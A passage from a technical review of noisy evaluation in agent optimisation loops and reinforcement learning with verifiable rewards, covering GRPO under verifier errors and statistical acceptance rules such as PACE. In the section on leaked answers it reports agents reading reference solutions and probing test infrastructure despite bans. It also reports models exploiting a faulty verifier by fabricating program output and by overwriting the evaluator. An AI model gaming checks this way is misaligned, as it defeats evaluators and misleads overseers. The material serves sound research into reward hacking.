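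Yu and colleagues traced this one example in a small experiment and didn't count how often it happened. In a second example, the damage was more ordinary and came from tasks that couldn't be done at all. After two of these failed, the optimiser wrote a prompt instructing the agent to search exhaustively. GEPA accepted the new prompt because the batch score rose from 8 to 9, but on a task that had previously taken five actions, the agent now browsed the site until it reached its limit of 30 actions.

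Their remedy adds a second language model, the curator, to read each task's history before every round. It skips tasks whose failures seem to come from the judge or the environment, and it can supply a reliable past success for comparison. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the prompts, the resulting prompts succeeded on 82.1% of held-out tasks across four websites, compared with 78.7% for plain GEPA. With Claude Opus 5, the figures were 84.5% and 79.5%. A simpler rule that skipped tasks after three passes or failures in a row did no better than plain GEPA on the GitLab tasks. A flaky task and a hard but learnable one can have the same record of passes and failures, so telling them apart requires reading what the agent did.

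### A learned habit or unclear instructions

Gui argues that agents look for leaked answers because they learned to during training. Many models train on real software projects in which passing tests earns a reward, and if those environments leak the answer, finding it is an easy way to get the reward. Alternatively, agents may be following unclear instructions literally. A developer fixing a bug may well check whether someone has already fixed it, and a prompt that asks only for passing tests doesn't prohibit this.

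The planted leaks offer some support for the second explanation. Roth and colleagues say the note in the `admin` folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. When the prompt contained no warning, an agent could reasonably think it was free to read the files. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. An agent that knew it was cheating and wanted to hide it probably wouldn't have disclosed this.

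Clearer prompts also greatly reduced cheating. A plain ban on opening solutions or tests lowered the rate to between 0% and 3.4% for four of the five models. In Kouremetis's experiment, increasingly strict warnings reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Jain notes that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the agent to work without stopping.

But a drop in cheating after a warning doesn't rule out a habit, since an explicit instruction can also override one. Cheating that continues after a clear ban is better evidence of a habit, because unclear wording can't easily explain it. Eight of the 22 models still passed some challenges by cheating under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.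 Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the planted files in 16% of runs after the prompt had told it not to read that folder.

In an older METR test from 2025, which Rogero reproduces, the wording of the prompt made even less difference. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences may be due to chance. The models in the planted-leak experiment responded much more strongly to warnings.

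Sometimes an agent understands an instruction well enough to look for a way around it, and uses a literal reading to excuse what it was going to do anyway. When the prompt told GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of `admin`, it noted in its reasoning that it had already run the files there, and that the rule prohibited reading them but not running them. In response to a warning about an information leak, Claude Opus 5 treated copying the answer as forbidden but consulting the reference solution's method as allowed, and then consulted it.

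The evidence that training is responsible is less direct. Gui's experiment shows that the behaviour persists on new problems without a leak, but not where the models acquired it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models, includes a more direct test. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was built on the same base model but trained mainly by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. R1-Zero exploited the checks substantially more often on identical tasks. This links the behaviour to how the model was trained, but doesn't show whether leaks in the training environments caused it. Isolating that cause would require training two copies of the same model, one in environments that leak the answer and one in the same environments with the leaks removed, and then testing both with clear and unclear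 instructions.

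## Training a model on an unreliable reward

Unlike an agent loop, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so errors in the reward can affect everything the model does later. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the usual way to train models on maths and programming problems, the model writes several answers to the same question and a verifier checks each one, often against a reference answer or a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely.

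The most widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. For G answers y₁ to y_G to a question x, with rewards r of 1 or 0, its basic update is

change in weights ∝ (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), with Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The *advantage* Aᵢ is the answer's reward minus the group's mean r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation s. If the verifier rewards two answers out of eight, those two have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. If it rewards all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

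### How random errors shrink the signal

Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards, and b the false-rejection rate, the share of right answers that it doesn't. Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, and the difference between them is

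J = 1 − a − b

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The table shows how a verifier with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and therefore J = 0.7, affects a model that answers a question correctly a quarter of the time.

| | Perfect verifier | a = 0.2, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 |
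| Average reward overall | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Right answer, compared with the average | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Wrong answer, compared with the average | −0.25 | −0.175 |

In the last two rows, the noisy values are exactly 0.7 times the clean ones. The verifier rewards one wrong answer in five, but these mistakes partly cancel over thousands of questions. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly.

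The result is exact for versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. In this example, the errors increase the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.43 to 0.48, so the signal falls to about 63% of its clean strength.

### Learning, drift or collapse

What this means for a whole training run is the subject of *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). In its simplest version, the analysis follows the probability p that the model answers a question correctly:

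dp/dt = η (J / σ) [p(1 − p)]²

The learning rate η and the standard deviation of the rewards σ are both positive, so the sign of J alone determines which way p moves. It rises towards 1 if J is positive, drifts at random if J is zero, and falls towards 0 if J is negative. On this account, random errors that leave J positive affect how fast the model learns but not the value p approaches. Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps at J = 0.5.

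Researchers tested the prediction by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing some of the verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result is an average of five runs.

| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
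| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J. With the error rates from the worked example, the model gained 5.8 points, while a perfect verifier produced a gain of 8.0. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, before any noisy run had caught up, so the experiment couldn't show whether the noisy runs would have reached the same final accuracy.

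### What J leaves out

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether extra computing makes up for noise. They trained two small Qwen models on the school maths problems in GSM8K and varied the number of answers per question. Using more answers didn't eliminate the accuracy loss from noise, and the returns to extra computing diminished sharply.

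One reason a gap can last is the *KL penalty* used in many training runs, which increases as the model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. Training settles where the effect of the rewards balances that of the penalty. A smaller J weakens only the effect of the rewards, so the model settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both derive this result. The experiment in the table had no KL penalty.

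False acceptances and false rejections can also do different amounts of damage at the same J. In the Python experiment, false acceptances did more (14.6%, against 16.0% for false rejections). Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but their formulas predict the opposite, that late progress is faster without false rejections.

The division by the standard deviation offers a better explanation. When a model usually fails and the only grading errors are false rejections, rewards are rare, so the division gives each one more weight. For a model that is right 13% of the time, with groups of eight answers, the average push towards right answers is about a quarter stronger with 70% false rejections than with 70% false acceptances. Above 50% accuracy, the push is stronger with false acceptances. This might help explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false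 rejections more harmful, if their models were already solving most of the maths problems.

J also doesn't account for which model is being trained. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie et al., 2025) trained models on maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of the questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5% to a peak of 72.0% on the benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero with 30% reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

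Lv and colleagues think the Qwen model had already learned to reason before this training, and that the training mostly made it reason more often. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded about 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to". The model's accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, but later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

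Even random rewards can appear to work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a maths-focused Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the test problems in earlier training. It could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

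A high score from a Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a noisy reward is good enough. This affects much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. If the verifier rewards some kinds of wrong answers more often than others, training can make those kinds more common.

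Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately built such errors into a verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
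|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

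Random errors lowered the Qwen model's score by a few points at most, and OLMo's by up to 13.5. When the verifier rejected a particular format, the models switched to another. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic almost as usual.

The two keywords had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise sensible solution. Once almost every answer contained the word and earned the reward, the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped, but the model kept the arithmetic it had already learned. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, then made up the program's output. This always earned the reward, while a real calculation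 earned it only when it was right, so the model stopped calculating.

In another experiment, the "python" error occurred only some of the time. When it occurred in 80% of cases, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. One run began to collapse, then partly recovered. When it occurred in half the cases, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage of answers containing the trigger when a perfect verifier scores them. But a perfect verifier's scores don't depend on how often the faulty one errs. A simpler explanation is that a trick that works half the time earns more reward than honest answers only while those are right less than half the time, and both models could soon do better than that.

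### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

Conditional advantage does help explain why some triggers are worse than others. Egashira and colleagues repeated the training with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase that earns a reward | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
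| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that usually appeared with right answers became more common as those answers did, and learning stopped early. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear with wrong answers, so the model learned to solve the sums without it. "Reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was twice as common. It came to dominate the model's output, and the model repeated its instructions instead of answering.

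A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can even cause more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, accuracy levelled off. Accepting them on only one side produced strictly fewer false acceptances at the start but worse final results, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A verifier error that is dangerous for some models can be harmless for others. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during its training run, so it never triggered the error and learned as if the verifier were perfect.

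These were artificial errors in a simple task. The survey also covers errors that occur in real verifiers or in more realistic tasks:

| Source of error | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Programming tests with gaps | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, with almost no effect on held-out accuracy |
| Reference answers replaced with the model's own wrong answers | Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% replaced and 9.8 points with all replaced |
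| A model judge that accepts typical opening phrases | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Another model judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers |
| An evaluation program that the model could overwrite | 99.9% of answers cheated and 1.2% were correct |

The gaps in the first two studies were fixed, and the model couldn't exploit them. In the programming study, the share of falsely accepted answers didn't grow over 800 steps, although the inflated training reward would have misled anyone who monitored only that. In the other three studies, the model found an exploit it could repeat. Deployed agents that tamper with their tests do something similar, but in training each success also makes the next attempt more likely. In the last study, the model's early attempts to cheat failed and became less frequent before it found a way that worked.

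Gupta and Joshi conclude from results like these that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The evidence comes mostly from maths and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results rest on one run or one combination of model and judge. The survey found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

### Why a measured error rate doesn't stay put

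An engineer can measure a and b before training by running the verifier on answers with known verdicts, but the measured a may not hold during training because it depends on which wrong answers were tested. Suppose a verifier accepts all right answers, and accepts wrong ones only if they contain a certain phrase. If 1% of the wrong answers contain it, a is 0.01 and J is 0.99. If training raises that share to 95%, a rises to 0.95 and J falls to 0.05, even though the verifier hasn't changed. In the experiment that rewarded near misses, the false-acceptance rate climbed to almost 1 by about step 50.

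The verifier's error rates can shift even if the model isn't exploiting anything. Better models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, done outside reinforcement learning, of a verifier without reference answers. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, so the false acceptance rate *a* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model that starts to solve hard problems will therefore have more of its right answers rejected.

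When the reward comes from the model's own majority vote, the verifier changes along with the model. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

Even the starting rate depends on details that researchers seldom report. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit, ran mathematically equivalent versions of reference answers through four configurations of widely used maths verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these versions. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the training reward. Little direct evidence yet shows how much the rates shift in practice for verifiers that do have a reference answer.

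### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known and the errors are random, El Mansouri and colleagues show how to remove the bias by replacing each reward r with

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.14 and a reward of 0 to −0.29. Right answers then earn 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Standard GRPO would cancel this correction when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the method also estimates what the standard deviation would have been without verifier errors.

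At these error rates, a small Qwen model trained with GRPO scored 75.7% on GSM8K without the correction and 77.9% with it, compared with 78.4% with perfect rewards. The researchers also tested two real reward models on maths problems, estimating a and b from questions with known answers. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was for a small Llama model whose verifier rejected 39% of right answers. They estimated a by altering numbers in correct answers, and those artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than the model's own.

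The correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. In versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean, it multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which affects the reward part of the update like a higher learning rate. This can restore the balance between the reward and a KL penalty, but some of the reported benefit may come from taking larger steps. In one test with artificial noise, a Llama model reached 71.0% when trained with corrected rewards and 65.7% with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also help the model generalise.

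The survey also describes a method from Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-rejection rate. It estimates this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. The table compares these corrections with two remedies that change the source of the reward.

| Method | Errors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues' correction | Random errors, real reward models | Up to 6.7 points higher on maths with real reward models |
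| Cai and colleagues' correction | Random errors, false rejections caused by format | 31.2 against 20.4 without correction on format errors |
| Small model rechecks every rejected answer | Real false rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher |
| Perfect verifier on some training steps | Exploitable false acceptances | Prevents most of the damage if used often enough |

In a separate study, Cai and colleagues' correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, but these errors depended on the question.

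No published test has applied either correction to a false acceptance that a model could exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work. The formula for r̂ replaces the rewards 1 and 0 with two other numbers, and the accepted answer still gets the larger one. An answer containing "python" would still get at least as much reward as any answer that was honestly calculated.

Egashira and colleagues found that occasional use of a perfect verifier can help. Using one on every tenth step was enough to avoid most of the harm from errors that had made learning level off. For the "python" error, a perfect verifier was needed on every second step, since with less frequent use the model still collapsed, only a little later. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer equally and had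 no further effect, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect one.

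## Rules for deciding when to accept a change

An engineer who can't replace the verifier can still change the rule that decides which candidates to keep. Greedy acceptance takes the least compute. The alternatives use more evaluations per decision, accept fewer changes, or show the agent less of the selection set. They help only against random error and overfitting to that set, not against fixed gaps or exploitable errors.

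### Comparing on the same items

The simplest improvement is to run the candidate and the incumbent on the same items under the same conditions and count only the items on which they disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* calculates how often a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. Five wins and no losses would occur by chance 1 time in 32 (3.1%), which passes at the 5% level, but four wins and no losses (6.3%) doesn't.

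The test limits how often a useless candidate passes if the engineer fixes the number of items in advance and tests one candidate on items that nobody has used to choose it. However, small sets rarely produce enough disagreements for a real improvement to pass. On 16 items, a candidate that changes only three answers can't pass, even if all three changes are for the better.

### Requiring a gain above the noise floor

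When the score is a number such as validation loss, the engineer can estimate σ, the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs of unchanged code, and accept only gains larger than some multiple of σ.

People often forget that both scores are noisy when they set a threshold for accepting a change. If the score from a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. A threshold of 2σ therefore accepts a change with no effect 8% of the time, rather than the 2.3% that "two sigma" suggests. Reducing that rate to 2.3% requires a threshold of 2.8σ. Even 2.8σ can be too low when most proposed changes are harmful, because the best threshold also depends on how good the proposals are.

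A high threshold also rejects most small improvements. If the incumbent's score has no measurement error, a candidate that is truly better by 1σ passes a 2σ threshold only 16% of the time.

### Re-running borderline winners

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, describe a team of agents that uses a compromise. All the agents build on one shared champion, so a false acceptance would spoil every later comparison, which they call "champion pollution". Their gate works as follows:

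1. Train the candidate once and subtract the champion's score from its score.
2. If the gain is more than 2σ, accept.
3. If the gain is positive but no more than 2σ, train the candidate again with a new random seed. Accept only if the second run also beats the champion.
4. Otherwise reject.

Clear winners and clear losers don't need a second run. The table shows how often each rule accepts a candidate, assuming the noise is normally distributed and the champion's stored score is exactly right.

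| True effect of the candidate | Greedy | Only gains above 2σ | AutoScientists gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ worse | 16% | 0.1% | 3% |
| None | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 1σ better | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| 2σ better | 98% | 50% | 97% |

The gate blocks most harmful changes and keeps most good ones, but a useless change still passes a quarter of the time. That rate depends heavily on the error in the champion's stored score. A useless candidate passes only 3% of the time if the stored score is 1σ too good, but 73% of the time if it is 1σ too bad.

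The system estimates σ from the pairs of runs that step 3 produces. It uses a conservative default until it has three pairs, then estimates σ from the data and stops updating it after five. With five pairs, the true σ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

On the five-minute training task from autoresearch, Gao and colleagues measured σ at about 0.0007 bits per byte from separate reruns. Starting from an already improved champion, the system accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730. The average gain was about 0.0007 per change, or one σ, so most probably passed through the second-seed check. A single agent running plain autoresearch from the same start accepted nothing in 100 experiments. But the two systems differed in many ways, and none of the published ablations removes the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

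### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

A loop that generates several candidates per round can split its evaluation items into two halves. It picks the best candidate on the first half, then accepts that candidate only if it also beats the incumbent on the second. Luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the second score.

That is true only the first time. If the loop uses the same two halves in every round, it selects each incumbent partly because it scored well by chance on the second half. Each half has only half the items, so its standard error is 1.41 times that of the full set. Since any positive result counts as confirmation, a useless candidate that reaches the second half still passes almost half the time.

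### Stopping when the evidence is clear

All the rules so far fix the number of runs in advance, which wastes runs on obvious cases. A *sequential test* evaluates the evidence after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Abraham Wald's classic sequential probability ratio test compares how likely the results are under two hypotheses. It updates the ratio after each run and stops when the ratio leaves a set range. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to check whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, a test of fixed size needs about 100 runs. Bhardwaj puts the sequential test's average at 52 runs if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The paper's own formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still roughly half as many runs as the fixed-size test needs.

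*AgentAssay* also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". If an agent must pass at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the runs don't settle whether it meets the requirement. With the same 90% pass rate over 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent meets the requirement. An acceptance rule needs a default for inconclusive results, and the natural default is to keep the current version.

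### PACE: betting on disagreements

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, is a sequential test for the decision that an optimisation loop has to make. It treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the next item. If both are right or both are wrong, go on to another item.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
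4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the items run out first, reject it.

Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. The candidate needs ten wins if it has one loss, eleven if it has two, and thirteen if it has three.

The threshold of 20 comes from the permitted error rate of 5%. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the disagreements, and the average stake after a bet is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1 times the stake before it. A player can't expect to profit from such a game, however they decide when to quit. If the stake reached 20 more than one time in 20, a player who quit at that point would end up with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, which is impossible. The probability of *ever* accepting a useless candidate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the loop checks the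 stake. This result is called Ville's inequality. McNemar's test doesn't offer this protection. Someone who checks it after every item and stops at the first significant result will exceed the 5% error rate.

This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. Betting half the stake each time works well for large improvements, but a loss halves the stake while a win multiplies it by only 1.5, so the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that gains 14% of the tasks and loses 8%, a true improvement of 6 points, wins 64% of them. Its stake grows so slowly that reaching 20 would take about 2,300 items on average. Betting 27% of the stake instead would cut that to about 360. An engineer who expects modest gains should therefore bet less than the published default.

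### What the PACE experiments found

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using another model to edit their prompts once per round. Each loop reused the same 40 questions to decide which edits to accept, and a separate set of 120 questions was used to measure whether the accepted edits had helped. An accepted edit counted as a false commit if it didn't raise accuracy on those 120 questions, so false commits include harmless edits.

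In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction. Removing it was the only large improvement available. The table shows averages over five runs on the maths problems in GSM8K.

| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False commits | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
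| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted the real improvement every time and nothing else. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it stopped early. Its 20-point advantage on the larger model isn't reliable, since the greedy runs had a standard deviation of 30 points.

In the second experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the agent's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false commits. PACE accepted at most one change in three runs. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest lost no accuracy even though all its accepted changes were false commits.

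These results are strong evidence against greedy acceptance in a noisy loop with little left to gain, but weaker evidence for PACE, because an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of items did just as well in the first experiment and almost as well in the second. A 57-point improvement is also very easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points with no false commits, while greedy acceptance recovered all 18 with 17% false commits.

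### Why the guarantee covers only one decision

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes, PACE may accept up to five of them on average, and a run with no false acceptances could be rare. An engineer could protect the whole run by dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates, which raises the required stake for each from 20 to 2,000 and takes 19 straight wins to reach. But the number of candidates in an open-ended loop isn't known in advance. ZayxShawn tried a correction that adjusts during the run, but at a stricter setting it rejected even the large planted improvement.

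The limit also assumes that the candidate was neither chosen nor written using results on the test items. If the loop picks the best of four candidates and then tests the winner on the same items, the chance of accepting a useless one can rise to 20%. Reusing the items in later rounds causes a similar problem, because the agent may have written its proposal in response to earlier results on them. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats PACE's behaviour over a whole run as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

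### Limiting what a reused set reveals

Another approach is to let the agent learn less from each evaluation. An engineer could apply the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard rule, to an agent loop by running the evaluator outside the agent's reach. The evaluator would do the following:

1. Score the candidate on the selection set.
2. If it beats the best published score by the margin, accept it and publish its score, rounded to the same precision.
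3. Otherwise, return the old best score and nothing else.

The agent then can't combine information from its failures, but it also can't learn from them. Prompt optimisers need examples of mistakes, and these can come from a separate pool of tasks, as they did in Hu and Tang's main experiment.

The Ladder guarantees only that the best published score is close to the truth. Blum and Hardt chose this modest goal because an earlier result had shown that answering every adaptive question accurately is infeasible. The guarantee also weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error below ε with M accounts requires a number of items proportional to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes eight times as many items. Ten agents that each get their own feedback and share what they learn act like ten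 accounts and may need ten times as many items as a single agent.

The *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, lets an analyst ask many more questions. The analyst works freely on a training set, and a program compares each result with that of the same analysis on a held-out set. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance of disagreements. The held-out set stays useful for very many questions, as long as few of the training results are overfitted.

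In an agent loop, the program would report a fresh score only when the agent's own tasks had become misleading. But the method needs a large held-out set. With a few dozen items, chance alone makes the two scores differ by several points, so the program would either use up its allowance on noise or need a tolerance wider than most gains.

### Reporting the result of a finished search

Even a loop that chose well can report an inflated score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that produces an estimate after the search has ended. SIREN takes a frozen shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search never used, and randomly splits the pool in half ten times. For each split, it scores the candidates on one half and gives higher-scoring ones more weight, then measures the weighted average of their scores on the other half.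 The final estimate is the mean over the ten splits, and its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 models on maths and law questions with two optimisers. When they picked the best candidate on the whole pool and reported its score on that same pool, the results were 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

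The reference is the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture, not of the single best candidate. The weights are almost equal at the published setting, where a candidate that scores 35% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and part of the estimated inflation of 1.0 to 3.1 points arises because the best candidate really is better than average. A comparison method picked a single winner on one half of the data and scored it on the other half, repeating this over ten splits. The resulting score was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's reported score. This gap is probably a better estimate of the inflation for someone who plans to deploy one prompt.

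SIREN also can't undo anything that happened during the search. If the loop has discarded its best version, the shortlist won't contain it.

### The rules over whole runs

Most of these rules look good when tested on single decisions. Hu and Tang tested both greedy acceptance and the other rules by replaying decisions with freshly drawn items. The table gives the average change in true accuracy per decision.

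| Rule | 16 fresh items | 128 fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 points | +0.50 points |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Choose on one half, confirm on the other | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | +0.66 |

The Bayes gate accepts a candidate if its expected true gain is positive, given its score and how proposals performed in a pilot run. The gate's averages leave out one of the seven settings, which had no pilot. With 16 items, every other rule avoided the losses of greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting fewer changes. With 128 items, greedy acceptance did about as well as the other rules.

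The advantage disappeared over complete runs that reused their items. The next table combines the results of the pre-registered study, which had 32 runs per rule and set size. A harmful change is one that lowered accuracy on the held-out items.

| Rule | 16 items: accepted, harmful | True gain | 64 items: accepted, harmful | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69, 19 | 7.2 points | 111, 34 | 9.3 points |
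| Choose, then confirm | 31, 5 | 5.6 | 60, 16 | 8.6 |
| Bayes gate | 50, 15 | 5.0 | 82, 25 | 8.1 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 3, 0 | 2.0 | 28, 5 | 7.7 |

McNemar's test and the confirmation step both reduced the share of harmful changes, but greedy acceptance had the highest average gain at both sizes. Greedy acceptance's lead over the confirmation step and the Bayes gate at 16 items could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the Bayes gate runs from 4.3 points worse than greedy acceptance to 0.1 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

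Missed gains explain much of this, because rejecting a good early rewrite lost far more points than accepting a few slightly bad later ones. On TREC, where the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction helped a lot, using McNemar's test with 16 items lost 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. On Banking77, where there was almost nothing to gain, greedy acceptance lost only 0.6 points, so a perfect filter could hardly have saved more than that.

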